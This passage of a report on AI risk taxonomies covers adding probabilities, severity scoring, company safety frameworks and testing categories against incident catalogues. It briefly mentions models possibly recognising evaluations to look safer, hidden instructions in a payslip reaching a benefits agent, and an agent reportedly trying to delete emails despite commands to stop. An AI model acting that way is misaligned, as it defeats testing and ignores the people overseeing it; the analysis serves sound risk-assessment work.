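These rates don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the team designed the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. GLM-5's rate was far lower than the 70.53 per cent of its predecessor, GLM-4.7, but Kumarage and colleagues say that such an improvement could reflect either better behaviour or a better ability to recognise a test. Scenarios that probed whether models notice they are under evaluation had the lowest average detection rate, 28.94 per cent, compared with 56.81 per cent for the game scenarios. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. If the second explanation is right, an assessor who treats low detection rates as low likelihoods will most underestimate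 the risk from models that are best at recognising tests.

The taxonomy ensures that every category has some tests, but not that the tests are good. Language models gave the scenarios an average of 2.92 out of 3 for effectiveness, while two human experts gave a sample of 70 scenarios an average of 2.34. Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote the scenarios, helped to rate their quality, and was one of the 11 models tested. Its detection rate was 46.77 per cent, near the middle of the group, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its favour, but using a separate model would have removed the doubt.

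The overall rate also depends on how many scenarios each category contains. GLM-5's rate was 6.0 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting badly specified goals) and 18.4 per cent for shaping information to influence human decision-makers. Adding more reward-hacking scenarios would lower the overall rate, so the same model would look safer.

### Adding probabilities correctly

Suppose the shop's assessors give the chatbot leak an annual probability of 1 per cent and file it under both "Access Control" and the privacy of individuals. If a manager adds up the categories, the leak contributes 2 per cent. The correct formula for two events A and B is:

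P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Both entries describe the same event, so the probability of A and B together is also 1 per cent, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 per cent. If the entries described two independent events, the total would be 1 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.99 per cent. Addition gives the right answer only when the two events can't both happen.

The error can become very large in a long list. If 100 different scenarios each have a 1 per cent probability, adding these gives a 100 per cent probability that at least one will happen. If the scenarios are independent, the actual probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If they all depend on the same rare failure and always occur together, the probability is 1 per cent. An assessor who knows only the individual probabilities can't tell where between 1 and 100 per cent the combined probability lies.

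The easiest way to avoid double counting is to give each scenario one identification number and treat categories as labels. People can then view scenarios under any heading but count each scenario only once when calculating a total for the whole system. This removes duplicates but does not account for dependence between different scenarios.

Expected losses are easier to combine. The benefits agent's backlog has an expected loss of at least 3 per cent of $10 million, or $300,000 a year. The assessor can add expected losses from different scenarios even if the scenarios depend on each other, as long as the same loss isn't counted twice. But a small chance of an enormous loss can have the same expected loss as a near-certain small one, so expected losses can't replace the severity levels.

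Even a correct total covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help an organisation compare safeguards or find the main sources of danger, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Double counting pushes the total up, but there is no reason to expect that to cancel out the missing scenarios.

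### Averages and peaks

The three disclosure rates in the Eticas example average 45 per cent, which describes none of the tests. The average doesn't show that the model disclosed nothing without pressure and failed badly under strong pressure. It is also easy to lower, since adding three more tests without pressure, each with a rate of 0 per cent, would halve it to 22.5 per cent.

Using the highest score avoids this but hides how widespread a problem is. The table shows invented severity scores for three systems on the same five tests.

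| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Average | 1.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Tests scoring 4 or more | 1 | 5 | 0 |

System A looks the safest by average score, although it failed one test as badly as possible. A and B look the same by highest score, although A may need only one repair and B probably shouldn't be in use. Reporting the highest score together with the number of bad results distinguishes all three systems. Eticas does something similar with its pattern labels, and the matrix in PRA for AI serves the same purpose.

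Averaging is even less suitable for the severity levels in PRA for AI, because each level is many times worse than the one below. The average of levels 1 and 6 is 3.5, which suggests a disaster with between 700 and several tens of thousands of deaths. But if those two levels represent 1 death and 500 million deaths, the average number of deaths is about 250 million.

### Whether coarse categories are good enough

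AI companies' safety frameworks mostly don't estimate risks in this way. They list a few areas of severe risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds at which the company will add safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues object that these coarse categories lump different risks together.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, would give the same rating to two different kinds of danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* quotes its "High" threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model would reach this threshold if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to anyone with basic training. The danger from a small number of experts with something new differs from the danger from a large number of beginners with something known in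 its likelihood, its severity and what might prevent it.

The Federation of American Scientists also criticised the early frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic because reasonable people could disagree about what "meaningfully improved" meant and neither company had stated how much risk it would accept. The Federation still thought the frameworks did more good than harm, and warned that too many numbers too early could lead developers to follow checklists where they should use judgement.

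*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, goes further. It reviews five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and argues that the companies list the risks they have identified when they should estimate the total risk. For example, Anthropic's framework left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the capability well enough. The paper argues that poor understanding is a reason to give a wide estimate, not to leave the risk out. It found no process for assigning probabilities in any of the five frameworks. Rogero also co-wrote the PRA for AI paper, so the two criticisms are not independent.

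Later reviews found some of the same problems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 16 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. By then OpenAI had defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that company frameworks cover a subset of risk domains and typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power.

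PRA for AI is open to a similar objection, since its bands are wide and it covers many risks in less depth than a specialist would. Wisakanto and colleagues accept these limits for the sake of breadth, which they think often helps decision-makers more than precision about a few threats. Suppose a developer knows that one threat has an annual probability between 0.09 and 0.11 per cent but has never looked at nine others. If one of those nine has an annual probability of about 5 per cent, even a very rough survey would have been more useful than the precise estimate.

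*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives another reason not to pursue precision too far. When data are scarce, a more detailed model needs more assumptions, and its results can change a lot when one of them changes. The extra detail then makes the results look more accurate than they are. Several weak sources of evidence may be enough for an estimate to the nearest factor of ten, and the data may support nothing more precise.

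This is a good defence of wide bands, but it doesn't answer the complaint about flattening. An assessor can give the expert and the beginners separate pathways and still put each in a wide band. The estimates are imprecise, but the two dangers stay separate and the reasons for each estimate stay on record. A single "High" rating loses that information, and adding a precise probability would not restore it.

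How much precision an organisation needs depends on the decision. The probability of the benefits agent's backlog is in a band from 1 to 10 per cent, so if the damage is $10 million, the expected loss is between $100,000 and $1 million. Suppose the office could prevent the harm by automatically pausing refusals whenever the queue of appeals gets too long. At $50,000, this would be worth doing anywhere in the band, even counting only the money. At $500,000, it would be worth doing only if the probability were above 5 per cent, and the office would have a reason to pay for a better estimate.

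## Adapting one taxonomy to different uses

The shop and the welfare office could use the same taxonomy, but they would need different entries. The shop has to protect its customer records, while the office also has to consider refusals, appeals and unpaid rent. A taxonomy is flexible if its users can change the lower entries, the tests and the weight they give each risk while the upper categories stay fixed. A regulator could then compare the shop's privacy risks with the office's, even if the two lists shared no individual entries.

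Some organisations plan for different uses. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use one taxonomy for all their audits and put sector-specific adjustments in annexes. The US standards institute NIST uses the term "profile" for a version of its AI risk framework adapted to one sector, technology or use.

There are five main ways to adapt a taxonomy, and most users will combine several.

| Method | Example | Main cost |
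|---|---|---|
| Adding branches | The office adds "claimants lose access to interpreters" | Two offices may add the same risk under different names |
| Selecting a subset | The shop leaves out biological weapons | Nobody may notice when an omitted risk becomes relevant |
| Customising definitions | The office counts a late payment as a financial loss only after a month | The same heading no longer covers the same things everywhere |
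| Offering several views | Lawyers group the entries by legal duty, and engineers by component | Every entry needs a label for every view |
| Linking entries by identifiers | Software matches the office's "wrong refusal" to an entry in a national list | Someone must judge whether the two entries mean the same thing |

### Customising the definitions

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has a framework for recording AI harms that leaves most definitions to its users. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) fixes only four elements: an AI system, an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, and a direct link between that event or issue and the system's behaviour. A harm event is harm that happened, while a harm issue is harm that didn't happen but reasonably could have.

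A direct link means the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after maintenance, so Hoffmann and Frase don't count the crash as an AI harm. They do count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

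Users can define everything else, including "AI", and their definitions can greatly change the results. For decades, American hospitals used a formula for kidney function that adjusted for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients, probably affecting the care of tens of thousands of people. CSET's version of the framework leaves this case out because it doesn't treat statistical formulas as AI. A researcher studying all kinds of algorithms could use the same framework and include it.

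CSET made several other changes when it fitted the framework to the AI Incident Database. It added a "near miss" level for tangible harms such as injury and financial loss. For intangible harms, it stopped distinguishing events from issues because the reports often had too little detail. It also kept only three categories of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. This version omits the privacy category suggested in the general framework, so the shop's leaked address could at best go under harm to rights. Hoffmann and Frase chose the three categories because they were common in the database, interested policymakers and were fairly easy to judge. These are good reasons for CSET, but a shop would probably choose different categories.

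To keep different versions comparable, Hoffmann and Frase ask users to document their goals, definitions and changes, with examples of difficult cases. They also recommend trying the new version on real incidents and revising it. Readers can use the documentation to find the differences between two versions, but not to recover information that users of one version never collected.

Someone who only adds to CSET's categories loses less. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses 13 types of harm, ten based on CSET's taxonomy and three new ones: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident can count under several types, so those counted under the new types don't have to be removed from the old ones.

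### Adding branches

La Malfa and colleagues extended a taxonomy of generative AI risks to cover AI agents at work. The original taxonomy, by Li and colleagues (2025), has 12 categories and 48 subcategories. La Malfa and colleagues generated 8,356 scenarios, then added 222 incidents from public databases and 11 agent failures from a study in which people attacked a group of live agents.

Like Slattery and colleagues, the researchers sorted what they could into the existing categories, then revised the categories to fit the rest. A language model sorted the generated scenarios, and the researchers sorted the real cases by hand. The revised taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories. Since the number of subcategories fell, the researchers must have merged or removed some, so anyone with records under the old taxonomy would have to re-sort some of those records.

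La Malfa and colleagues don't say in the main paper how many scenarios didn't fit at first, which would show how badly the old taxonomy needed extending. Their usability test gives an indirect indication. Twenty-six workers each sorted five new scenarios using three taxonomies, and could answer "no good fit". They successfully classified 97.7 per cent of the scenarios with the new taxonomy and 96.2 per cent with the one by Li and colleagues, a difference of two scenarios out of 130.

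The old categories could cover nearly every scenario, and the new ones mostly made sorting easier. Workers rated the new taxonomy 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 5.46 for the old one. They preferred the new one in 54 comparisons and the old one in 30, and had no preference in 46. The workers also tried the AI Risk Repository's seven domains. They could classify 96.9 per cent of the scenarios, but they put 52 per cent under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and a category that broad is little help to an employer deciding what to do.

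The real cases were also more useful than their number suggests. The category "geopolitical and security risks" exists only because of them, since no generated scenario fell under it. The language model had generated its scenarios by working through individual office tasks, which are unlikely to suggest risks such as war.

La Malfa and colleagues also checked their 15 categories against ten earlier classifications. None had a full match for operational failures or strategic failures. But one of them, TASRA, covers only harms to whole societies, so a company's bad strategy falls outside its scope. The comparison shows what a workplace taxonomy can add. Finding what it leaves out would require checking the earlier classifications' categories against the 15.

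National conditions can call for new branches too. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 types of AI risk for India, with cases so far mainly from education and lending. One is caste bias, as when a credit model trained on the histories of upper-caste city dwellers turns down other borrowers. This would fit under "unfair discrimination" in almost any taxonomy, but a tester with only that broad heading and a foreign checklist may test only for race and sex bias.

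Aggarwal and colleagues say they worked from the bottom up, collecting Indian cases and grouping them, but their three questions about causes (timing, entity and intent) are the ones in the AI Risk Repository. They adapted the timing answers by dividing the period after development into deployment and usage. The deployment stage covers cases where a model's outputs don't suit local conditions, a common worry when a country imports its models.

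The taxonomy records causes separately for each sector because no single set of causes fit them all. A school's system may give wrong answers because it still uses last year's syllabus, while a bank's chatbot may invent loan terms by mixing web pages with internal documents. Both failures belong in the category "incorrect output", but they have different causes and need different repairs.

*ASTRA* also shows that categories added to a taxonomy can fall outside its definition of risk. Aggarwal and colleagues count something as an AI safety risk only if a new version of the AI could reduce it, yet their list includes power cuts that stop a lesson on a smart board. An Indian school has good reason to worry about power cuts, but a new version of the AI would not prevent them. They also use "situational awareness" for the risk that designers assume fast internet and modern devices. Many AI safety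 researchers use the same phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, so software that matched entries by name would group two unrelated risks.

### Selecting and regrouping entries

Most users need fewer entries than a full taxonomy contains. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's taxonomy of the same name, which originally sorted risks by where they arise: input, inference (when the model is running), output, and non-technical sources such as governance. Companies decide which of the listed risks apply to their product and record the ones that don't. IBM's accompanying tools can use a language model to suggest which risks matter for a given use.

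Recording the rejected risks, with the reason for each, is worth the effort. If the shop writes "no payments, so no payment fraud" and later lets its chatbot issue refunds, someone can see that the reason no longer holds.

A compulsory core of risks also limits the damage from a bad selection. Leone de Castris argues in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* that many AI applications share a set of baseline risks, while other risks depend on the use. An organisation could let its teams add risks to the baseline but require senior approval to remove any.

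Regrouping risks is safer than selecting among them because every entry stays on the list. Leone de Castris looks at the same risk from the company's side and from the individual's. A company that processes personal data illegally may face fines and lose customers, and the people whose data it processes lose their privacy. A finance director and a data protection officer can each group the same list in their own way.

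La Malfa and colleagues labelled their generated scenarios by whether the agent assists a worker or replaces one, and the two views differ greatly.

| Category | Agent assists a worker | Agent replaces a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Capability erosion | 97% | 3% |
| Erroneous actions | 69% | 31% |
| Operational failures | 17% | 83% |
| Financial losses | 9% | 91% |
| Employment displacement | 1% | 99% |

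These are percentages of generated scenarios, not of real harms, but they show that a filter can easily mislead. The welfare office's agent decides most claims alone, so an assessor might select only the scenarios where an agent replaces a worker. That would remove nearly all the scenarios about workers losing their skills, which still matter because the office needs caseworkers who can judge an appeal. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems fall between the two modes. The office should use the label to decide which scenarios to read first, but still read the rest.

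### Linking entries by machine-readable identifiers

Once an organisation has several versions and views of a taxonomy, it needs a reliable way to tell which entries are the same. Golpayegani and colleagues do this with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and their relations that software can process. Each concept has a permanent web address, so its meaning doesn't depend on the label someone gives it.

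The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) began as a single ontology, which was split because it became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. AIRO has 56 general concepts, such as "risk source", "consequence" and "AI deployer". VAIR has 402 specific concepts that fall under these, such as "education" as a domain or "student" as a person whom a system affects. As the text of the EU's AI Act changed, the general concepts stayed mostly the same while the specific ones kept growing in number. This is some of the best evidence that the upper part of a taxonomy can stay fixed, although it comes from one law over three years.

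The ontologies can help an organisation work out whether the Act treats its system as high-risk. For the systems that the Act lists by use, Golpayegani and colleagues reduce the question to five concepts: domain, purpose, capability, user and the people affected. The benefits agent works in public services, its purpose is to decide who is eligible for support, and it affects claimants. Software could compare this description with the Act's list, which includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. If the EU changes the list, the office can run the comparison again with the same description.

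Other people have reused the general part, AIRO, more than the detailed part, VAIR. Of the 63 works citing the original AIRO paper, 22 reused AIRO, while 8 of the 58 works citing the VAIR paper reused VAIR. IBM uses AIRO. Detailed entries reflect the purposes of whoever wrote them, so it makes sense that others reuse them less. Golpayegani and colleagues did not try to make their ontologies comprehensive, and tested them on only three example systems. VAIR has 118 purposes but only five kinds of impact, so a user who wants to record harms in detail would have to add most of the impact categories.

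A link between two taxonomies is also only as good as the judgement behind it. The IBM Atlas links "hallucination", where a model produces false statements, to an entry called "overreliance" in a security organisation's list. The two are related, but hallucination is a fault in the model's output, while overreliance is a mistake by its user. A company that treated them as equivalent could test its model for false statements and believe it had also checked whether its staff trust the model too much. Each link should therefore record whether the match is exact, close, broader or narrower.

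Identifiers also need version numbers. Eticas has broadened its entry for leaks of personal data to cover sensitive information in general, and the old identifier now redirects to the new one. A test that a model passed under the old entry covered only personal data, but someone who follows the redirect could easily assume it covered trade secrets too. Eticas avoids this by recording which version each audit used.

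### When results stop being comparable

Two organisations can use the same categories and still produce results that shouldn't be compared. Suppose two welfare offices test the same agent, and both give it 4 out of 5 for privacy risk and 2 out of 5 for risk of wrong decisions. The first office counts privacy double and gets an average of 3.3. The second counts wrong decisions double and gets 2.7, so the agent looks safer there only because of the weights. Different weights are legitimate, since the offices may have different duties, but each office should also publish its unweighted scores.

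Changes to definitions do more damage because no calculation can undo them. If one office counts every late payment as a financial loss and the other counts only those over a month late, a reader needs the individual records to compare their totals. The same problem arises when one organisation changes a definition between years.

An organisation can test a proposed change by sorting 50 old entries under both the old and new definitions. If nearly all stay in the same category, it can continue its yearly figures with a note about the change. If many move, it should re-sort its old entries or start a new series. Dividing an existing category into subcategories rarely causes this problem, because the organisation can still add their counts to get the old total.

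### AI agents as a test

A new technology may need a new top-level category, not just new lower-level entries, and taxonomy builders have disagreed about whether AI agents do. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, IBM has added a fifth category, for agentic risks, to its Atlas. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also give agents a top-level category, partly to highlight that the major regulations predate the wide use of agents. Leone de Castris instead lists autonomy and human oversight among the risk sources that arise when any AI system interacts with its surroundings. PRA for AI also has no category for agents, and its aspects were enough to find the benefits agent's hazards.

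A separate category makes agentic risks easy to find, even for a regulator who knows little about agents. But "agentic" is a type of system, while IBM's other categories are based on where a risk originates. Hidden instructions in a payslip reach the benefits agent while it is running, so the risk could go under either inference or agentic risks. IBM would need a rule for such cases, and so would anyone comparing records from before and after the change.

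Adding a category could seriously distort yearly comparisons. Suppose a ministry records 60 privacy incidents in one year and 70 in the next. If it files 30 of the 70 under a new "agents" category, its privacy total falls from 60 to 40, even though the number of privacy incidents rose.

In a taxonomy of harms, it is usually better to record the type of system as a label than as a category. A claimant whose address leaks has suffered the same kind of harm whether an agent or an ordinary chatbot leaked it. If every entry has such a label, the ministry can list all the risks from agents together and still count privacy incidents as it did before. But a label doesn't prompt assessors to look for risks, so they would need a separate instruction to consider what changes when a system can act without approval.

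The case for a new category is stronger where several agents interact, because the risk may not come from any one of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) builds a separate taxonomy for such risks, using scenarios from electricity grids and social welfare. Suppose claimants at the welfare office begin to use their own AI agents, which appeal against every refusal within seconds. The office's agent and the claimants' agents could all work as intended, so an assessor who examined each one separately might find nothing wrong, yet together they could leave the caseworkers with more appeals than they can read.

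This kind of risk is also easy to neglect. When MIT used a language model to rate a collection of AI governance documents, multi-agent risks were among the subjects that the fewest documents covered. A taxonomy of risk sources should therefore include interactions between agents, but they don't need a top-level category. Slattery and colleagues made them a subdomain, which left their seven domains unchanged. In the welfare example, the harm is still that people with valid claims wait for their money, which a taxonomy of harms already covers if it includes financial loss.

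## Checking the categories against recorded harms

Builders of a top-down taxonomy can test it by sorting recorded harms into its categories. If a harm fits no category, or two people put it in different ones, the taxonomy needs fixing. The test can still miss problems, because each kind of catalogue leaves out some harms.

### What the main catalogues collect

*TIME* describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports (Booth, 2026). According to *AI Incident Roundup*, the database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought its numbering to 1,618 (Atherton, 2026).

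The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*) uses software to find events in the news. It listed about 19,565 in early December 2026. This total includes hazards as well as harms, and the software often records a warning as a hazard. On 2 December, for example, it listed Elon Musk's warning that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction, and gave the type of harm as "Physical (death)".

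Other catalogues collect what people have written about possible harms. AIR 2024 sorts the risks mentioned in government rules and company policies into 314 categories in four tiers. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) reviewed academic literature on threats to whole societies or economies. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. They recorded the risks described in the papers without judging whether those risks were plausible.

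In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) looked for risks in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. They collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and extracted 2,863 distinct risks. Most developers had written nothing about risk. Only 64,116 cards had a section on it, and 52,983 of those still contained the template text asking for details.

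The Reddit study by Rowe and colleagues uses accounts from people who use AI or live with its effects.

A catalogue is a poor test of any taxonomy that shares its sources. Slattery and colleagues built the AI Risk Repository's categories from published frameworks, so we should expect those categories to cover the risks in academic papers. Uuk and colleagues even consulted TASRA when they chose their search terms. Reddit posts are a more demanding test of expert-written categories.

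### Building categories from Reddit posts

Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 Reddit communities with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They then used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to process 5.7 million posts in five stages, and two researchers checked samples of its output.

| Stage | What the model did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Selected 575,000 posts about AI harms | 35 of 50 selected posts belonged there, and about 1 of 50 rejected posts should have been selected |
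| Coding | Labelled six features of each post, such as who suffered the harm | 67% to 100% of labels were right, depending on the feature |
| Summarising | Described each harm in two or three sentences | 93% of summaries were factual and 96% complete |
| Building categories | Merged 1.6 million concepts into 43,000, then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories | No direct check, but a comparison with the AI Risk Repository |
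| Sorting | Gave each post one or more categories | 89% of 129 labels were right |

The model fees came to about $3,500, so a company could afford to repeat the exercise regularly.

The filter probably found less than the 97 per cent of posts about harm that Rowe and colleagues report. They measured that figure on equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, but in the full collection the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. Of the 50 rejected posts they checked, one was about harm. If the same share holds across all 5.2 million rejected posts, the filter missed roughly 100,000 posts about harm. About 400,000 of the selected posts were about harm, so the filter would have found about 80 per cent of the total. This estimate depends on a single misclassified post and could be far off, which is a good reason to check many more rejected posts.

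The filter also let in many posts that weren't about AI harms. If these made up 30 per cent of the selected posts, there were some 170,000 of them, yet the model put only 21,629 posts under "Other". It must therefore have put most of the irrelevant posts in the harm categories. Many are probably in "user frustration and dissatisfaction", which holds 45 per cent of all the posts, including about 99,000 about minor annoyances.

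The categories also deserve some suspicion. Eleven of the 12 have exactly four subcategories, and the other has three. Rowe and colleagues had asked for two to eight, and harms are unlikely to divide so evenly. The model also built the categories from only the most common concepts, so they may leave out rare harms, including new ones that few people had experienced yet. Although the model had no existing taxonomy to follow at this stage, its training data probably included several, so any resemblance to them is less impressive.

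### What the posts added and what they missed

Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. They judged that its categories fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3. Some of the partial matches are generous. For example, "Competitive dynamics", which includes developers racing each other, counts as partly covered because the Reddit taxonomy has a subcategory for exaggerated marketing.

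The three missing subdomains are power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Some posts discuss them, but too few for the model to form a category. More than 70 per cent of the posts describe harm to the person writing, and it is hard to trace pollution or a concentrated market to a particular chatbot. The academic literature has almost the opposite gaps. Uuk and colleagues have categories for power, the environment and harms to non-humans (including the development of AI that can suffer), but none specifically for scams or leaks of personal data.

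Rowe and colleagues argue that expert taxonomies treat privacy as one harm, while Reddit users describe four. The last column of this table uses the researchers' matches between the two taxonomies.

| Privacy harm | Posts | Example | Matching subdomains in the AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | Someone who used a chatbot as a therapist fears a leak, even after deleting the account | Compromise of privacy |
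| Surveillance and tracking | 21,638 | A new employee learns that AI has been monitoring their calls, and quits the same day | Compromise of privacy; disinformation, surveillance and influence |
| Training on data without consent | 8,091 | Someone's privacy settings revert after every major update | Devaluation of human effort |
| Leaks of business data and code | 6,896 | A junior developer pastes more than 200 customer records into a chatbot | Compromise of privacy |

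The repository merges some of these harms and separates others. Training without consent falls under a subdomain about the value of human work, where an assessor worried about privacy might never look. Distinguishing the harms is useful because their remedies differ. Clearer rules on deletion would help with the first, and settings that survive an update would help with the third.

A builder could put all four under an existing privacy category, but leaked source code isn't a privacy harm if the definition covers only what others know about a person. The builder would have to widen the definition or put business secrets elsewhere. Since the model divided nearly everything into four, there may also be a fifth kind that it didn't separate.

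Grief over a discontinued AI companion is closer to a real omission. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. About 8,500 posts describe it, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Assessors could easily miss this harm because they usually look for harm from using a product, not from losing it. Advance notice and a way to export old chats would help, but a safer model would make no difference.

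### What developers, researchers and journalists notice

Rao and colleagues sorted three sets of data into the repository's seven domains: risks that developers named in model cards, risks that researchers described in the 967 entries then in the repository, and actual harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | Not given separately | 27% |
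| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Not given separately | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers write mostly about faults they can find by testing a model, such as bias and errors, and say little about how other people might misuse it. One model card for a text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", leaving readers to infer that those faces could be used in a deepfake scam.

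Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The developers' gap on malicious use is large, but the researchers' is only 5 percentage points, and some of that may come from differences in labelling. People labelled the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it classed as malicious use 32 risks that people had put in other categories, about 3 per cent of the repository.

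The developers' percentages also include repeated text. Of the cards with a risk section, 96 per cent had a section identical to another card's, probably because many developers adapt an existing model and keep its documentation. A few widely copied warnings could account for much of the developers' column.

The comparison is most useful for deciding where a taxonomy needs more detail. Fraud and manipulation make up 15 per cent of the incidents, so a single entry for "scams" is probably not detailed enough. Socioeconomic harms make up only 4 per cent, but this isn't a reason to cover them in less detail, because such gradual harms seldom make the news.

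Rao and colleagues' results also show how a missing category can stay hidden. They sorted the developers' risks a second time with a DeepMind taxonomy that has no category for system failures. Risks with no clear place went into "representation and toxicity", which grew to 62 per cent of the total, so a check only for unplaced entries would have missed the problem.

### Fixed categories against free labels

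*The AI Risk Observatory* compared free labels with its ten fixed categories of company risk and concluded that no category was missing, but this took some judgement. Six of the eight themes in the labels match a category directly. The researchers had to assign the other two, data governance and model ethics, to the nearest categories, regulatory and reputational risk. None of the ten categories is about privacy, so a leak of customers' data would count mainly as a compliance or security problem for the company. This may suit investors, but a privacy regulator could reasonably say that the test had found a gap.

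Free labels can also miss a common risk. "Operational/technical", which covers errors and unreliable outputs, did not emerge as a theme, even though the main analysis found it in 18 per cent of company reports from 2024, making it the second most common category that year. It may have disappeared when the researchers merged the labels.

Even a complete set of categories can be hard to apply consistently. *The AI Risk Observatory* compared the model's choices among the ten categories with one person's, dividing the number of labels both chose by the number at least one of them chose. The average was 0.33, the score a passage would get if the person chose only cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, reputation and workforce. The researchers think the model was often right to add labels, but they had no second annotator, so they couldn't measure how closely two people would have agreed.

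### A procedure for testing a taxonomy

A small team can combine the useful parts of these studies:

1. Write down the category definitions, and decide what results would lead to a change.
2. Draw about 100 harms that the builders haven't used, from at least two kinds of catalogue.
3. Have two people sort them separately, with "no category fits" and "too little information" as options.
4. Count the unplaced and the disputed harms.
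5. Read a sample of the entries in the most crowded categories.
6. Revise the taxonomy, then repeat the test with new harms.

At five minutes per harm, the sorting takes each person just over eight hours.

For its sample, the welfare office from earlier could take 50 recent entries from the AI Incident Database and 50 complaints from its own claimants. If it used the OECD monitor, it would first have to remove entries that are only warnings. Company reports would be of little use, since *The AI Risk Observatory* found descriptions of real AI incidents in only 4 of 9,821 reports.

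Random selection helps, but it can't correct for bias in how a catalogue's entries were collected. Atherton groups 25 of the 148 new incidents under political influence, and 14 of those concern Kosovo because Atherton had searched specifically for older cases there. The office could limit how many entries it takes from any one cluster of related incidents.

**Sorting.** This table shows how four incidents from Atherton's list might fit the AI Risk Repository's subdomains.

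| Incident | Possible subdomains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers reportedly used an AI image of a missing puppy to get money for a fake vet's bill | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Placed |
| An AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness | Disputed |
| Pricing software allegedly helped petrol stations coordinate higher prices | Power centralisation; multi-agent risks | Disputed |
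| A college's name-reading system reportedly skipped graduates at their ceremony | Lack of capability or robustness | Placed, but only by its cause |

In the last case, the subdomain describes the software's fault but not what the graduates lost, so a builder who wants a taxonomy of harms should count the case as unplaced.

The sorters should not see anyone else's answers before giving their own. Rowe and colleagues had two researchers judge whether the model's labels were right, and the two researchers agreed on 72 per cent of the posts. People who start without suggestions would probably agree less often, because a plausible label is easy to accept. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three schemes that people have already applied to its incidents, including CSET's and the AI Risk Repository's. After the sorting, these labels are useful to compare with the sorters' answers.

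A few harms that fit no category matter most if they have something in common. For example, the OECD monitor assigns the harm type "Other" to a lawsuit by parents who say that Google's Gemini is eroding their children's critical thinking. If several similar cases appeared under "Other", harm to education might need its own category.

Finding no unplaced harms in a sample is encouraging but does not prove that the categories cover the whole catalogue. If every harm in a random sample of 100 fits a category, up to 3 per cent of the catalogue could still fit none, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For the OECD monitor, that would be nearly 600 entries.

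**Counting the disputed.** The share of harms on which the sorters agree can be misleading, because people who sort at random also agree sometimes. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

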